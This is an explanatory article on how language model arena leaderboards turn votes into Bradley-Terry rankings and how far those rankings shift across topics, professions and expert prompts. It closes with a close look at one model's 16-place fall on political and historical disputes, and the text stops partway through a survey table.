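# How stable arena rankings of language models are across topics, and what a drop in one topic does to the overall ranking

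## How an arena turns votes into a ranking

A language model arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two models with hidden names answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operator pools the votes, uses them to estimate each model's strength, and publishes the models in order of strength. The best-known arena opened in the spring of 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego. It later changed its name to LMArena, and then to Arena in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard.

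The usual alternative to an arena is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) pointed out that benchmark questions leak into the data companies use to train their models, and that much of what people ask a chatbot has no agreed right answer. An arena avoids both problems, but its ranking depends on who votes and what they ask. A model may win most battles about code, lose most battles about history, and still get a single position in the overall ranking.

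### From a prompt to a vote

When a user asks a question, Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side, which it calls a battle. The user votes for one answer or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". A user who can't decide can keep chatting until one model seems better. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible don't count toward the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists other filters, such as removing conversations in which a model reveals its identity and votes from users whose voting pattern looks arbitrary.

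Since a redesign in May 2025, users can ask a follow-up after voting. Two newly drawn models then answer it, with the winning answer from the last round as their context. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 30% of votes are on such follow-ups and that one session ran to 118 votes. Follow-up votes affect the scores. In later rounds, Google's Gemini models won less often and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often.

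In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from its ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it had been turning into battles since March. Voters in those battles tended to favor the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a correction for each tendency.

### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of a model's record is its win rate, the share of its decisive votes (those where the voter picked a winner) that it won. Win rates are hard to compare because models do not face the same opponents. The platform's designers paired models of similar strength more often, because those match-ups take the most votes to settle, so strong models tended to face strong opponents.

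A model's overall win rate can mislead because it depends on which opponents the model faced, as the early data show. Chiang and colleagues published the win rate and number of battles for every pair among twelve models. From these figures, Claude 2.1 won about 39% of its battles against the other eleven, while Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, won about 46%. Yet Claude 2.1 won 58% of the battles between the two. Two-thirds of Claude 2.1's battles were against OpenAI's two GPT-4 models, which topped the list, compared with 16% of Llama's.

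A Bradley-Terry score corrects for this. The method, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives every competitor one number and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two of those numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is A's score minus B's.

If model A is rated 20 points above model B, it should win 53% of decisive votes: 20 divided by 400 is 0.05, ten to the power −0.05 is 0.891, and 1/1.891 is 0.529. A gap of 50 points gives 57%, 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. The 400 in the formula is a convention from chess ratings and doesn't affect the order of the models, as Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent explain in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of Compar:IA, the French government's arena.

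The operator estimates the scores from the votes by a method called maximum likelihood. Any set of scores gives each recorded vote a probability, and the fitting procedure searches for the set that makes the whole record most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one, and a loss to a strong opponent lowers it only a little. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, the formula gives A a 64% chance of beating C, even if A and C have never met. The fit also weights the votes so that pairs which met often do not count for more than pairs which met rarely.

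The ratings put Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B in the right order. *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, lists Claude 2.1 at 1118 points and Llama 2 70B at 1069. A 49-point lead implies that Claude wins 57% of their battles, close to the 58% it actually won.

That post also explains why LMSYS gave up Elo, the chess rating system it had used until then. Elo updates the ratings after every game, so recent games weigh more. This suits players who improve with practice, but a released language model mostly stays as it is, and the order of its battles should not matter. (News reports often call the scores "Elo" to this day.)

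Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction. The operator therefore has to fix one model's score. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena fixed Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, at 1114. A score of 1500 is meaningful only relative to other scores, and scores from two separate fits are comparable only if both fix the same model at the same score.

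The main assumption is that each model has a single strength, so the formula cannot represent a model that beats a rival on code and loses to it on history. For such a pair, the fit produces one gap somewhere between the two results, and where it falls depends on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues did not expect the assumption to hold exactly, and they chose a way of computing error margins that remains valid when it fails. But those margins measure only how precisely the votes determine the blended score. Finding out how far a single topic departs from that score requires fitting a separate ranking to the votes in that category.

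### Ties and style

In a good share of votes, the voter doesn't pick a winner. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, which pulls their scores together. A percentage from the formula therefore means wins plus half of the ties. Arena also publishes a version of its leaderboard that leaves out ties. Vote counts there are about a quarter lower, and the scores are more spread out. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in mid-November 2026, was 36 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash on that version and 29 points ahead on the main one.

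Voters also respond to presentation, so a long answer with headings and bullet points may win votes that a plainer answer of equal substance would not. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced an adjustment for this, called style control, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024). For every battle, they measured how the two answers differed in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and they included those differences in the fit alongside the models. The fit then estimates how much each difference affects the vote, and each model's score reflects its strength against answers of similar length and formatting.

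They measured the length difference as a share of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (word pieces) is therefore a 2% difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but a 33% difference between answers of 40 and 20. Length mattered far more than the other features. With the adjustment on, the small model GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

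Arena's main text board now applies style control, which can change a model's rank substantially. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked 11th on the board without style control on 27 October 2026 and 31st on the board with it on 18 November, though models added in between may account for some of the 20-place drop. The French data allow a cleaner comparison because both rankings use the same votes. In those data, a fuller adjustment that also covered vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more.

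It is much less clear whether the adjusted order is better. An answer may be long because it is complete, and adjusting for length then removes some real quality along with the padding. Li and colleagues concede that their analysis is observational and cannot rule this out. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both versions of the French ranking with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better. They recommend publishing both side by side, which seems right. Anyone comparing two rankings should also first check that both use the same setting.

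### From scores to ranks

Sorting the scores gives what Arena calls the raw rank, with one place for each model and no shared places. Every score has a margin of error, though, and since November 2025 the site has printed a rank spread next to the raw rank. This is Arena's version of a rank interval, the range of positions a model could hold given the uncertainty in the votes. LMArena defined its two ends like this:

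- The best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth on Arena's board of 18 November 2026 with 1507 points, plus or minus 6, so its interval ran from 1501 to 1513. Its best possible rank was 3, because two Google models had intervals entirely above 1513. Its worst was 10, because nine models, including those two, had intervals that reached 1501 or higher after rounding. This definition is cautious, since to reach third place Opus 5.5 would have to be at the top of its interval while every rival was at the bottom of its own.

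Before the change, the site printed only each model's best possible rank, which favored new models. A model with few votes has a wide interval, so its best possible rank can be higher than that of a model with a better score. On the November board, for example, the old rule would have listed Kimi K3.1 Pro 9th and Kimi K3 11th, both from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 had the higher score, with 1487 points from 41,402 votes, while K3.1 Pro had 1485 points from 3,995 votes.

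### The public votes and the current board

Outside researchers work with the samples of votes that Arena releases. Most studies use the July 2025 sample, arena-human-preference-140k, which holds 135,634 judgments of 53 models made between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Each row contains the two conversations, the names of the models, the outcome, the vote's place in its session and tags for a few categories such as mathematics and creative writing. Ties and "both bad" make up 27.5% of the judgments. That leaves about 98,000 decisive votes across all topics, or about 3,700 per model on average, since each vote involves two models.

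Studies differ in which rows they count. *Arena 140K*, a version of the set from Stanford's AIMS Lab, has 128,287 items from the 53 models. It scores "both bad" as a loss and a tie as half a win.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the company's open-source ranking code, includes a ranking fitted to the 140k votes without style control. In that ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by 26 points, but only 18 points separate fourth place from tenth.

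The late-2026 board is even more crowded. The table below shows a few of its rows for 18 November. The model names come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
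| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |
| 20 | Kimi K3 (Max) | 1487 ± 4 | 41,402 | 11–32 |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Max) | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |
| 28 | GLM 5.3 (Max) | 1482 ± 5 | 31,604 | 15–47 |

Fourth place and twentieth place are 20 points apart, so by the formula the fourth-placed model should win 53 of every 100 decisive votes against the twentieth. The next 30 places cover only 16 points, down to 1471. Even the leader should win no more than 58% of its votes against the model in 50th place, and 62% against the one in 100th. Most people who tried two of these models on a few prompts could not tell which ranked higher.

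With scores this close, a model's rank can change even when its score barely does. A week later, IT之家 listed Kimi K3 two places lower, although its score had risen by one point, because three new models had entered above it. Kimi K3.1 Pro had lost three points and dropped five places.

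## How prompts are sorted into topics, and how far rankings then move

A topic ranking uses the same method as the overall ranking but fewer votes. As LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains, the operator keeps only the battles whose prompts belong to the topic and fits the scores again. The new order can differ from the overall one because voters prefer different models on those prompts, or by chance because the sample is smaller. It also depends on which prompts the operator assigns to the topic.

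### Arena's categories

On Arena, one message can have several category tags or none. A request for a Python script that solves an equation might count toward both coding and mathematics, while a greeting might count toward neither. Because the categories overlap, their vote counts don't add up to the overall total.

In November 2025, Arena added a second scheme, which sorts prompts by occupational field. Eight fields have their own boards:

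- software and IT
- writing, literature and language
- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and finance
- mathematics
- law and government
- medicine and healthcare

These boards differ greatly in size. On 22 November 2026, the Arena board for Software & IT had 3,086,586 votes, a third of all text votes. The Legal & Government board had 274,108 in December 2025. The model ranked first there had only 326 votes and a margin of ±34 points, so its rank interval ran from 1 to 13.

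The same update introduced Arena Expert, a set meant to contain the hardest prompts. It includes 5.5% of all prompts, while an older set called Hard includes about a third. Arena picks Expert prompts by their depth of reasoning and specificity, not by who wrote them. A difficult exam question pasted in by a student could well be included, although a help page from Arena (2026) describes Expert prompts as the work of "expert contributors".

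Arena also revises its category definitions, which can change a model's rank without any new votes. On 16 October 2025, it narrowed its Coding category by removing prompts that looked like code but weren't about coding, such as text with markdown formatting. It applied the new rule to past data too, so Coding scores are now based on a smaller set of battles. A Coding rank from September 2025 may not be reproducible from later data.

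The mix of prompts can change even when the topic definitions don't. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from one-model chats that had been turned into battles. These chats have longer and harder prompts than ordinary battles, and more of them involve coding. Arena also added such votes from the preceding months, which changed the mix of prompts behind the overall ranking too.

### A topic map built from the prompts

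Arena chose its categories in advance. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built theirs from the prompts in Arena's July 2025 public sample. They worked in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-5 mini wrote a short English description of each prompt's topic. Without this step, the grouping might have put prompts together because they shared words, even if they asked for different things.
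2. An embedding model turned each description into a list of numbers, such that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means divided the descriptions into 400 clusters. It starts with 400 center points, assigns every description to the nearest one, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, proposed broader categories to hold the clusters. Fully automatic hierarchies had mixed broad and narrow topics at the same level, so the researchers corrected the result by hand. They added 10% of the broader categories themselves and moved 13% of the clusters.

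The finished map has 8 top-level categories, 53 mid-level ones and 400 clusters. Web Frontend, for example, is a mid-level category within Software Development.

The researchers tried sorting the prompts into 100 to 600 clusters, in steps of 100. With 400 or more, the clusters had noticeably more distinctive vocabularies, which suggests that they captured specific topics. But more clusters meant fewer votes in each, and the chance that two models' score ranges overlap rose almost linearly with the number of clusters. No number was clearly best, so the researchers chose 400 as a compromise.

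An average cluster holds only about 340 judgments, so each of the sample's 53 models appears in it about 13 times. An average mid-level category holds about 2,600 judgments, or 97 appearances per model, of which roughly 70 produce a decisive vote. Jung and colleagues made their main comparisons at the middle level, where they had far more data.

Would a different clustering have given different answers? To find out, they ran the whole procedure twice for each of the six cluster counts. In every run they noted which prompts fell into the fifth of mid-level categories whose rankings departed most from the overall ranking, and which fell into the fifth that departed least. The runs agreed on 86% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce, was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. (Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement.)

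This is decent evidence that some kinds of prompts change the model rankings more than others, however the prompts are clustered. But it covers only the two extremes, and a given model's rank in a category could still change from one clustering to the next.

The map also shows what people type into an arena. Programming and related topics make up about 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts are bare greetings such as "hi there", and 205 are versions of a question about the number of r's in "strawberry". Voters chose a winner in 79% of the greeting battles, compared with 72.5% of battles across the whole sample, even though the two answers to a greeting were often nearly the same. Many of those votes must be close to arbitrary, but they count as much as any others.

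### How far the order moves

For each mid-level category, Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate and compared that ranking with the overall one. They left out ties and adjusted the win rates of models with few votes, which would otherwise have been unstable. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

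A correlation of ρ between two rankings of n models means that a model's rank typically changes by √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1)/6) places (the root mean square). The last column below gives this change for 53 models.

| Mid-level category | Correlation with overall order | Typical move, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Engineering; Home Maintenance; Server & Storage | above 0.93 | under 6 |
| Simple Queries & Quick Facts | 0.76 | 11 |
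| Web Frontend | 0.70 | 12 |
| Data Processing & Analysis | 0.60 | 14 |

Two unrelated orders would differ by about 22 places on this measure. The overall ranking is therefore informative even in the category that differs from it most, and it is a good guide in the three categories that match it most closely. The other 47 categories fall between 0.76 and 0.93. Some of the movement in every category is due to chance, since two samples of votes on the same topic would also produce different orders.

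The overall ranking works about equally well for server administration and home repairs but much less well for web design, which is also programming, so the difference isn't between technical and everyday topics. It may be that voters can check the answers in topics where the overall ranking works poorly. They can see whether a web page looks right or a table has the right numbers. In topics where the overall ranking works well, people mostly want advice, which is harder to check on the spot. This is a guess that nobody has tested on these data.

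Win rates, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, do not account for which opponents a model faced. Some of the shifts in the table may therefore reflect differences in opponents rather than topics, but Jung and colleagues' figures are not enough to tell how many.

### Two models' specialties

Data Processing & Analysis is at the bottom of the table partly because of Anthropic's Claude models. None of the eight Claude models in the sample ranks in the overall top 20, but three rank in the top five in this category.

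Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain why voters had preferred the winning answers. Its explanations consistently attributed Claude's wins to correctness and precision in handling structured data. That is plausible, but a model told which answer won can usually produce a reason for it. Claude's low overall position may also be partly due to presentation, because these rankings don't use style control, the adjustment that moved an earlier Claude model up in 2024.

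MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has the largest single deviation. It ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 decisive votes and lost 30. That 82% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 265 Arena points over the opponents it met. It won 95% on algebra problems and 92% on advanced number theory.

MiniMax-M1's strength in mathematics is almost certainly real. The researchers compared its win rate in mathematics with its win rate in all other categories, and the difference had a z-score above 8, meaning the two rates were more than 8 standard errors apart. With 53 models and 53 categories, there are about 2,800 such comparisons, so chance will produce a few large scores, but it would hardly ever produce one above 5.

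MiniMax-M1 ranks first in mathematics by votes but fourth on accuracy alone. Jung and colleagues looked at 2,143 battles over problems with a definite answer, in which two AI judges agreed about whether each response was correct. Both responses were correct in 67% of these battles, and voters still picked a winner in more than half of those. Only one response was correct in another 23%, and voters chose it 74% of the time. An arena's mathematics ranking therefore reflects both accuracy and how models explain their answers. The researchers attribute MiniMax-M1's first place partly to concise, well-structured answers that show their working.

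In contrast to these two cases, many models performed about equally well in every category, and their ranks changed because other models overtook them or fell behind. The Chinese model Kimi K2 fell 16 places on a narrower set of prompts, those about political and historical disputes.

### Expert prompts

Rankings also change with prompt difficulty. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* calculated an "expert advantage" for each model, its score on Expert prompts minus its score on general prompts. It used data from 1 December 2025, with style control on, and covered the 139 models that scored at least 1300.

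The clearest example is two models with nearly equal scores on general prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1465, so Opus could expect to win 49% of their battles. On Expert prompts, Opus scored 85 points higher, at 1545, and Grok scored 25 lower, at 1440, which raises Opus's expected win rate to 65%.

LMArena adjusted the Expert scores before comparing the two sets of scores, because they come from separate fits. If the adjustment moved every Expert score by the same amount, it doesn't affect the 110-point swing between the two models, because it cancels out when one advantage is subtracted from the other.

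Opus 4.5's advantage of 85 points was the largest of any model. It probably overstates the effect, because the model had joined the text board on 26 November, five days before the date of the data, and only about one prompt in 18 is an Expert prompt. The reasoning version of Opus 4.5, which reasons at length before answering, had an advantage of 52 points, which may be closer to the true figure for both versions. The reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5, a smaller Claude model, had an advantage of 57 points.

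The median reasoning model gained 15 points from the switch, while the median among other models was a loss of 9. The groups overlapped widely, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, lost 11 points. Newer models also tended to gain, and older or smaller ones tended to lose. Google's small open Gemma models lost between 33 and 70 points.

Part of this pattern might come from wider score gaps on expert prompts. According to Arena, these prompts separate models more sharply, so strong models would show an advantage and weak ones a disadvantage even if the ranking stayed the same. This cannot explain the difference between Opus and Grok, which started with about the same score, but it could account for some of Gemma's losses.

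### Ranks on the boards of late 2026

The table compares ranks across three current Arena boards to show how much a topic changes the order of models. The overall and Software & IT ranks are from 22 November 2026, and the Creative Writing ranks are from 20 November, when that board held 1.5 million votes. The votes and rank intervals in the table come from the overall board as it stood a few days earlier.

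| Model | Votes, overall | Rank interval, overall | Overall | Software & IT | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 4,273 | 1–3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 20,779 | 1–3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 15,793 | 3–10 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 45,469 | 3–10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 84,375 | 3–11 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | not yet listed | not yet listed | 8 | below 15 | 1 |
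| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 20,511 | 3–14 | 9 | below 15 | 8 |

Three of the seven models hold the same place on all three boards. Opus 5.5 ranges from third to ninth, but those places all fall within its overall rank interval, so its topic ranks are not evidence that it is better at one topic than another. The same four models lead the overall and Software & IT boards, which share 11 of their top 15 models.

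Claude Fable 5.2's rank changes the most across topics. It is first in Creative Writing, eighth overall and outside the top 15 in Software & IT. The model was also brand new, and its lead in Creative Writing shrank from 9 points on 20 November to 4 points on the Arena board two days later, so first place there was not yet secure.

The margins around scores widen when a category has fewer votes. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1526 overall, with a margin of 10 points either way. In the category for conversations with several turns, it scored 1564 with a margin of 25, based on only 605 votes, a seventh of its overall total.

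The extra 38 points there do not mean that it is better at long conversations, because all models' scores can be higher or lower on one board than on another. Carbon scores 22 points higher in Software & IT than overall, but every model for which Arena displays both scores also does better there, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro gains 48 points. Relative to MiMo, Carbon therefore does 26 points worse in software than it does overall.

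Further down the ranking, models move more. Arena lists both an overall rank and a Software & IT rank for 315 models without cost data, most of them older. About half rank within seven places of their overall position in Software & IT, and about 40 move more than 20 places. Google's Gemma 3 12B drops the most, from 244th to 291st, and IBM's small Granite 4.2 3B rises the most, from 305th to 261st. No model ranked 330th or lower moves more than 15 places.

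These figures understate the difference between software and everything else, because software votes make up a third of the votes behind the overall ranking. Comparing the software ranking with one based only on the other two-thirds would show larger moves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of mid-2025, ranks much lower in software than it does overall. In mid-November 2026 it had 124,742 votes and a score of 1445, with a margin of 2 points and a rank interval of 79 to 102. On 22 November it ranked 95th overall but 132nd in Software & IT, 30 places below the bottom of that interval. Five models had joined the board in between, too few to explain the gap. If a third of its votes concern software, its margin there would still be only about 3.5 points.

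The drop is almost certainly real, but it is not large. On the overall board, the 37 places below Gemini 2.5 Pro span only 21 points. If scores on the software board are packed as closely, the model would win 47 out of 100 decisive votes against rivals it would otherwise match, a difference most users would not notice.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro looks like the opposite case. It ranked 31st overall in mid-November and 13th in Software & IT a few days later. But it had only 4,064 votes, and its overall rank interval ran from 13 to 54. It may be stronger in software than in other topics, or its overall rank may have been too low.

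### A second arena, sorted by profession

Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, runs an arena called Showdown. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported at Showdown's launch that it would rank models by users' region, profession and age group, using votes from contributors in more than 100 countries. The contributors get free access to leading models and may skip any vote. Scale knows their occupations from their résumés, while Arena can only infer its users' occupations from their prompts.

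In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the topic of a prompt from the person who wrote it. They sorted the voters in 108,176 battles from May 2024 to November 2025 into 12 professions. Then they fitted two statistical models of the votes, one with professions and one without, and tested whether including professions improved the predictions by more than chance would explain.

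Profession did affect which models people preferred. Adding professions added 209 parameters, so the test statistic would be around 209 if profession had no effect, but it was 393. Controlling for topic as well lowered it to 305, still far more than chance would produce. Measured by the excess over 209, about half of the effect remained. This suggests that lawyers and engineers prefer different models partly because they ask about different things, and partly for reasons that broad topics don't capture.

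Gu and colleagues split 32,535 coding battles into those judged by software engineers and those judged by everyone else, then ranked the models separately for each group. All four Claude 4.5 models in the comparison scored much higher with the engineers.

This fits the other evidence on Claude. Claude did better on data processing in the public Arena votes and on Expert prompts in LMArena's comparison, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rank about ten places higher in Software & IT than overall. Anthropic's two newest Fable models don't follow this pattern.

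The engineers may also have been asking different questions within the same topic. In Scale's data, they and other technical professionals wrote half of the prompts about managing large server systems, but only 19% of those about building and training AI models. Legal professionals wrote an even smaller share of the legal prompts, just 3.7%, and about half of those were highly difficult. If Arena's visitors are similar to Scale's, its Legal & Government board mostly reflects how people without legal training judge the answers they get.

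## The 16-place fall on political and historical disputes

Kimi K2 fell further than any other model when Jung and colleagues ranked the models on political and historical disputes alone, to 16 places below its overall rank. It also took sides more often than any other model, in about 30% of its answers to those prompts. The votes provide little evidence that voters dislike a chatbot that takes sides, although these two results suggest it. Kimi K2's record on these prompts is also so short that the fall may not have a political cause.

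### How the answers got their labels

Jung and colleagues started with the 2,895 items in their History & Geopolitics category. Many questions about history have settled answers, so they used three language models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5) to find the disputed ones. Each model judged whether people could reasonably disagree about each prompt because of their culture or politics. At least two of the three models classified 1,158 prompts as disputed, and these prompts had 2,316 answers in total.

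The same three models then voted on each answer. They labelled 139 answers (6%) "non-pluralistic", which roughly means that the answer argues for one side instead of setting out several views. Another 22 answers (1%) were refusals.

The labelling instructions apply the label to answers that argue for a side, distort the facts about who governs a territory, or evade a sensitive historical event, including by refusing to discuss it. An answer that evades a question about the Tiananmen Square protests could therefore get the same label as one that argues for Taiwanese independence, though voters might react to the two very differently. The instructions give Tiananmen, Taiwan and Hong Kong as examples, which may have made the models more likely to flag answers on Chinese subjects.

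Jung and colleagues also sorted the disputed prompts into six types. The shares below come from their counts.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Position-taking | Share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgments, such as which side is right in a conflict | 88 | 19 | 21.6% | 1 |
| Political or historical issues in China | 249 | 41 | 16.5% | 17 |
| Geopolitical conflicts | 162 | 18 | 11.1% | 2 |
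| Human rights issues | 42 | 3 | 7.1% | 0 |
| Evaluations of leaders, policies and events | 444 | 29 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Predictions | 173 | 10 | 5.8% | 0 |

(Jung and colleagues print 16.4% for human rights, the same figure as for China, but three out of 42 is 7.1%.)

The position-taking column adds up to 120, not 139, probably because it counts prompts and both answers took a position on 19 of them. If so, each share is the percentage of prompts where at least one of the two answers took a position. The rate per answer would be lower, between 11% and 22% for value judgments.

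To check the labels, three people read all 139 position-taking answers and 139 of the others, chosen at random. Jung and colleagues compared the people's majority vote with the models' using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and got 0.726. Agreement was lower among the three people (0.576) and among the three models (0.656), so what counts as taking a position is partly a matter of opinion.

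An alpha of 0.726 on a sample like this means the two majorities disagreed on about 14% of the answers, or 38 out of 278. If the models had wrongly flagged all 38, only about 100 position-taking answers would remain. But if half of the 38 were answers the models had missed, the same miss rate across the whole set would add about 300 more. The true share of position-taking answers would then be about 18%, three times the reported 6%.

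### A short record

Jung and colleagues call Kimi K2's sample small, but they don't give its number of votes, its starting rank or a rank interval. Kimi K2 must have started in 37th place or higher to fall 16 places, because only 53 models were ranked.

If voters picked a winner as often on these prompts as elsewhere, the 1,158 battles produced about 840 decisive votes, or 32 per model. Kimi K2 probably had fewer, because it had only about two weeks to collect votes, while the oldest models had 100 days. Its full name, kimi-k2-0711-preview, dates it to 11 July 2025, Arena added it to the text leaderboard on 17 July, and the sample ends on 25 July. With so few votes, chance alone could move a model's rank by many places.

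The 30% figure is just as uncertain. If Kimi K2 gave 20 answers to disputed prompts, 30% would be six of them, and its true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The figure would also depend on which prompts the model got. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write neutral passages on 14 political topics and measured where each passage fell between the two sides. Differences among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, made up 88% of the variation, and they came mainly from the wording of the request.

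Small samples also make it less surprising that one model had both the largest fall and the highest rate of position-taking. If the two measures were unrelated and every model had the same number of votes, the chance of one model topping both would be one in 53. The chance is higher when vote counts differ, because a model with few votes is more likely than others to have an extreme result on each measure.

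The ranking method could have added to the fall. Jung and colleagues adjusted the win rates of models with few votes in their topic rankings, but they don't say whether they did so for the disputes. Such an adjustment typically adds imaginary votes at an average win rate. Suppose one model wins 12 of its 20 votes and another wins 60 of its 100, so both win 60%. Adding ten wins and ten losses to each record gives the first model 55% and the second 58%. The first model now ranks lower only because it has fewer votes. If Kimi K2 started near the top, an adjustment like this would have pulled it down.

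### Do voters punish position-taking?

In 81 of the battles, only one answer took a position and the voter picked a winner. The answer that took a position won 54% of these battles, with a 95% interval of 44% to 65%. This result shows no clear preference either way, although Jung and colleagues had expected voters to favor the answers that presented many sides.

The reported p-value of 0.25 appears to be one-sided, because it matches the chance of getting at least 44 heads in 81 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a result at least that far from an even split in either direction is about 0.5.

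A test on 81 battles can miss a fairly large effect. If the true win rate of position-taking answers were 60%, the test would miss the effect more than half the time. If it were 65%, the test would detect the effect about three times in four. Labelling mistakes make detection harder because they mix the two kinds of answer and pull the measured win rate toward 50%.

Still, the interval limits how much a general dislike of answers that take a position could have hurt Kimi K2. At the bottom of the interval, 44%, taking a position lowers an answer's score by about 42 Arena points. Kimi K2 took positions in 30% of its answers, so its average loss would be about 13 points. In LMArena's own ranking of the same votes, 18 points separate fourth place from tenth, so a 13-point loss might move a model near the top down about four places, far fewer than 16.

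This estimate is too low if the models that take positions are unusually strong. A model that normally wins 60% of its votes but only 54% when it takes a position loses votes by taking one, and the comparison of 81 battles does not adjust for each model's usual win rate.

Kimi K2's positions may also have been unpopular. The 54% is an average over positions that voters liked and disliked. If Kimi K2 lost every battle in which it took a position and won half of the others, its win rate would be 35%, low enough to cause a very large fall. So the votes are evidence against a general penalty for taking positions that is large enough to explain the fall, but they can't rule out that voters disliked what Kimi K2 said.

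If taking positions loses a model votes, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the next two on the list of models that take positions, should have fallen too. Jung and colleagues don't report whether they did.

### Other explanations

Kimi K2 may have fallen only because it faced strong opponents. If the dispute ranking uses plain win rates, as the topic rankings do, a few extra battles against Gemini 2.5 Pro would have lowered its rank.

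Presentation could also have contributed to the fall, since the rankings did not use style control. Kimi K2's answers on politics may have been shorter or plainer than those of its rivals. The public data include the length and formatting of every answer, so this can be checked.

The language of the prompts could also explain the fall. According to LMArena (2025), slightly more than half of the prompts collected after the May 2025 redesign were in English. Amayuelas and colleagues found that language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in models' neutral passages as the choice of model did. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) placed five models on a political scale, and four or five of the ten pairwise orderings reversed between English and Spanish or French. If a large share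 of Kimi K2's few battles were in one language, its rank on disputes may partly reflect its rank in that language.

Refusals may explain some of the losses. China accounts for 17 of the 21 refusals in the table, and a user who asks about Tiananmen and gets no answer will probably vote for the other model. But Jung and colleagues don't say how many of the refusals were Kimi K2's. Separate labels for arguing, evading and refusing would show which behaviors voters punish.

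Follow-up questions also complicate the comparison. After a tie, LMArena gives each of the two new models the previous answer from its own side of the screen, so one model may continue a balanced conversation while the other continues a one-sided one. Restricting the comparison to first votes would remove this problem.

A single analysis of the public votes could test most of these explanations. It would fit Bradley-Terry scores to the disputed prompts and add terms for length, formatting and whether a model takes a position, much as style control does. The last term would estimate how much taking a position lowers a model's score when its opponent is equally strong. With only 81 relevant decisive battles, the estimate would have a margin of error of at least 75 points either way, so it would detect only a large effect. New votes on Kimi K2 would help more, because a fall caused by chance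 should mostly disappear in a second sample.

### How voters' politics changes the order

The best evidence on how people judge political answers comes from a survey outside the arenas. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on disputed issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI answers without knowing which model wrote them. The prompts came from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph on each view. Five models also gave their default answers.

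The table gives average approval across 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on an issue, whatever they called themselves.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
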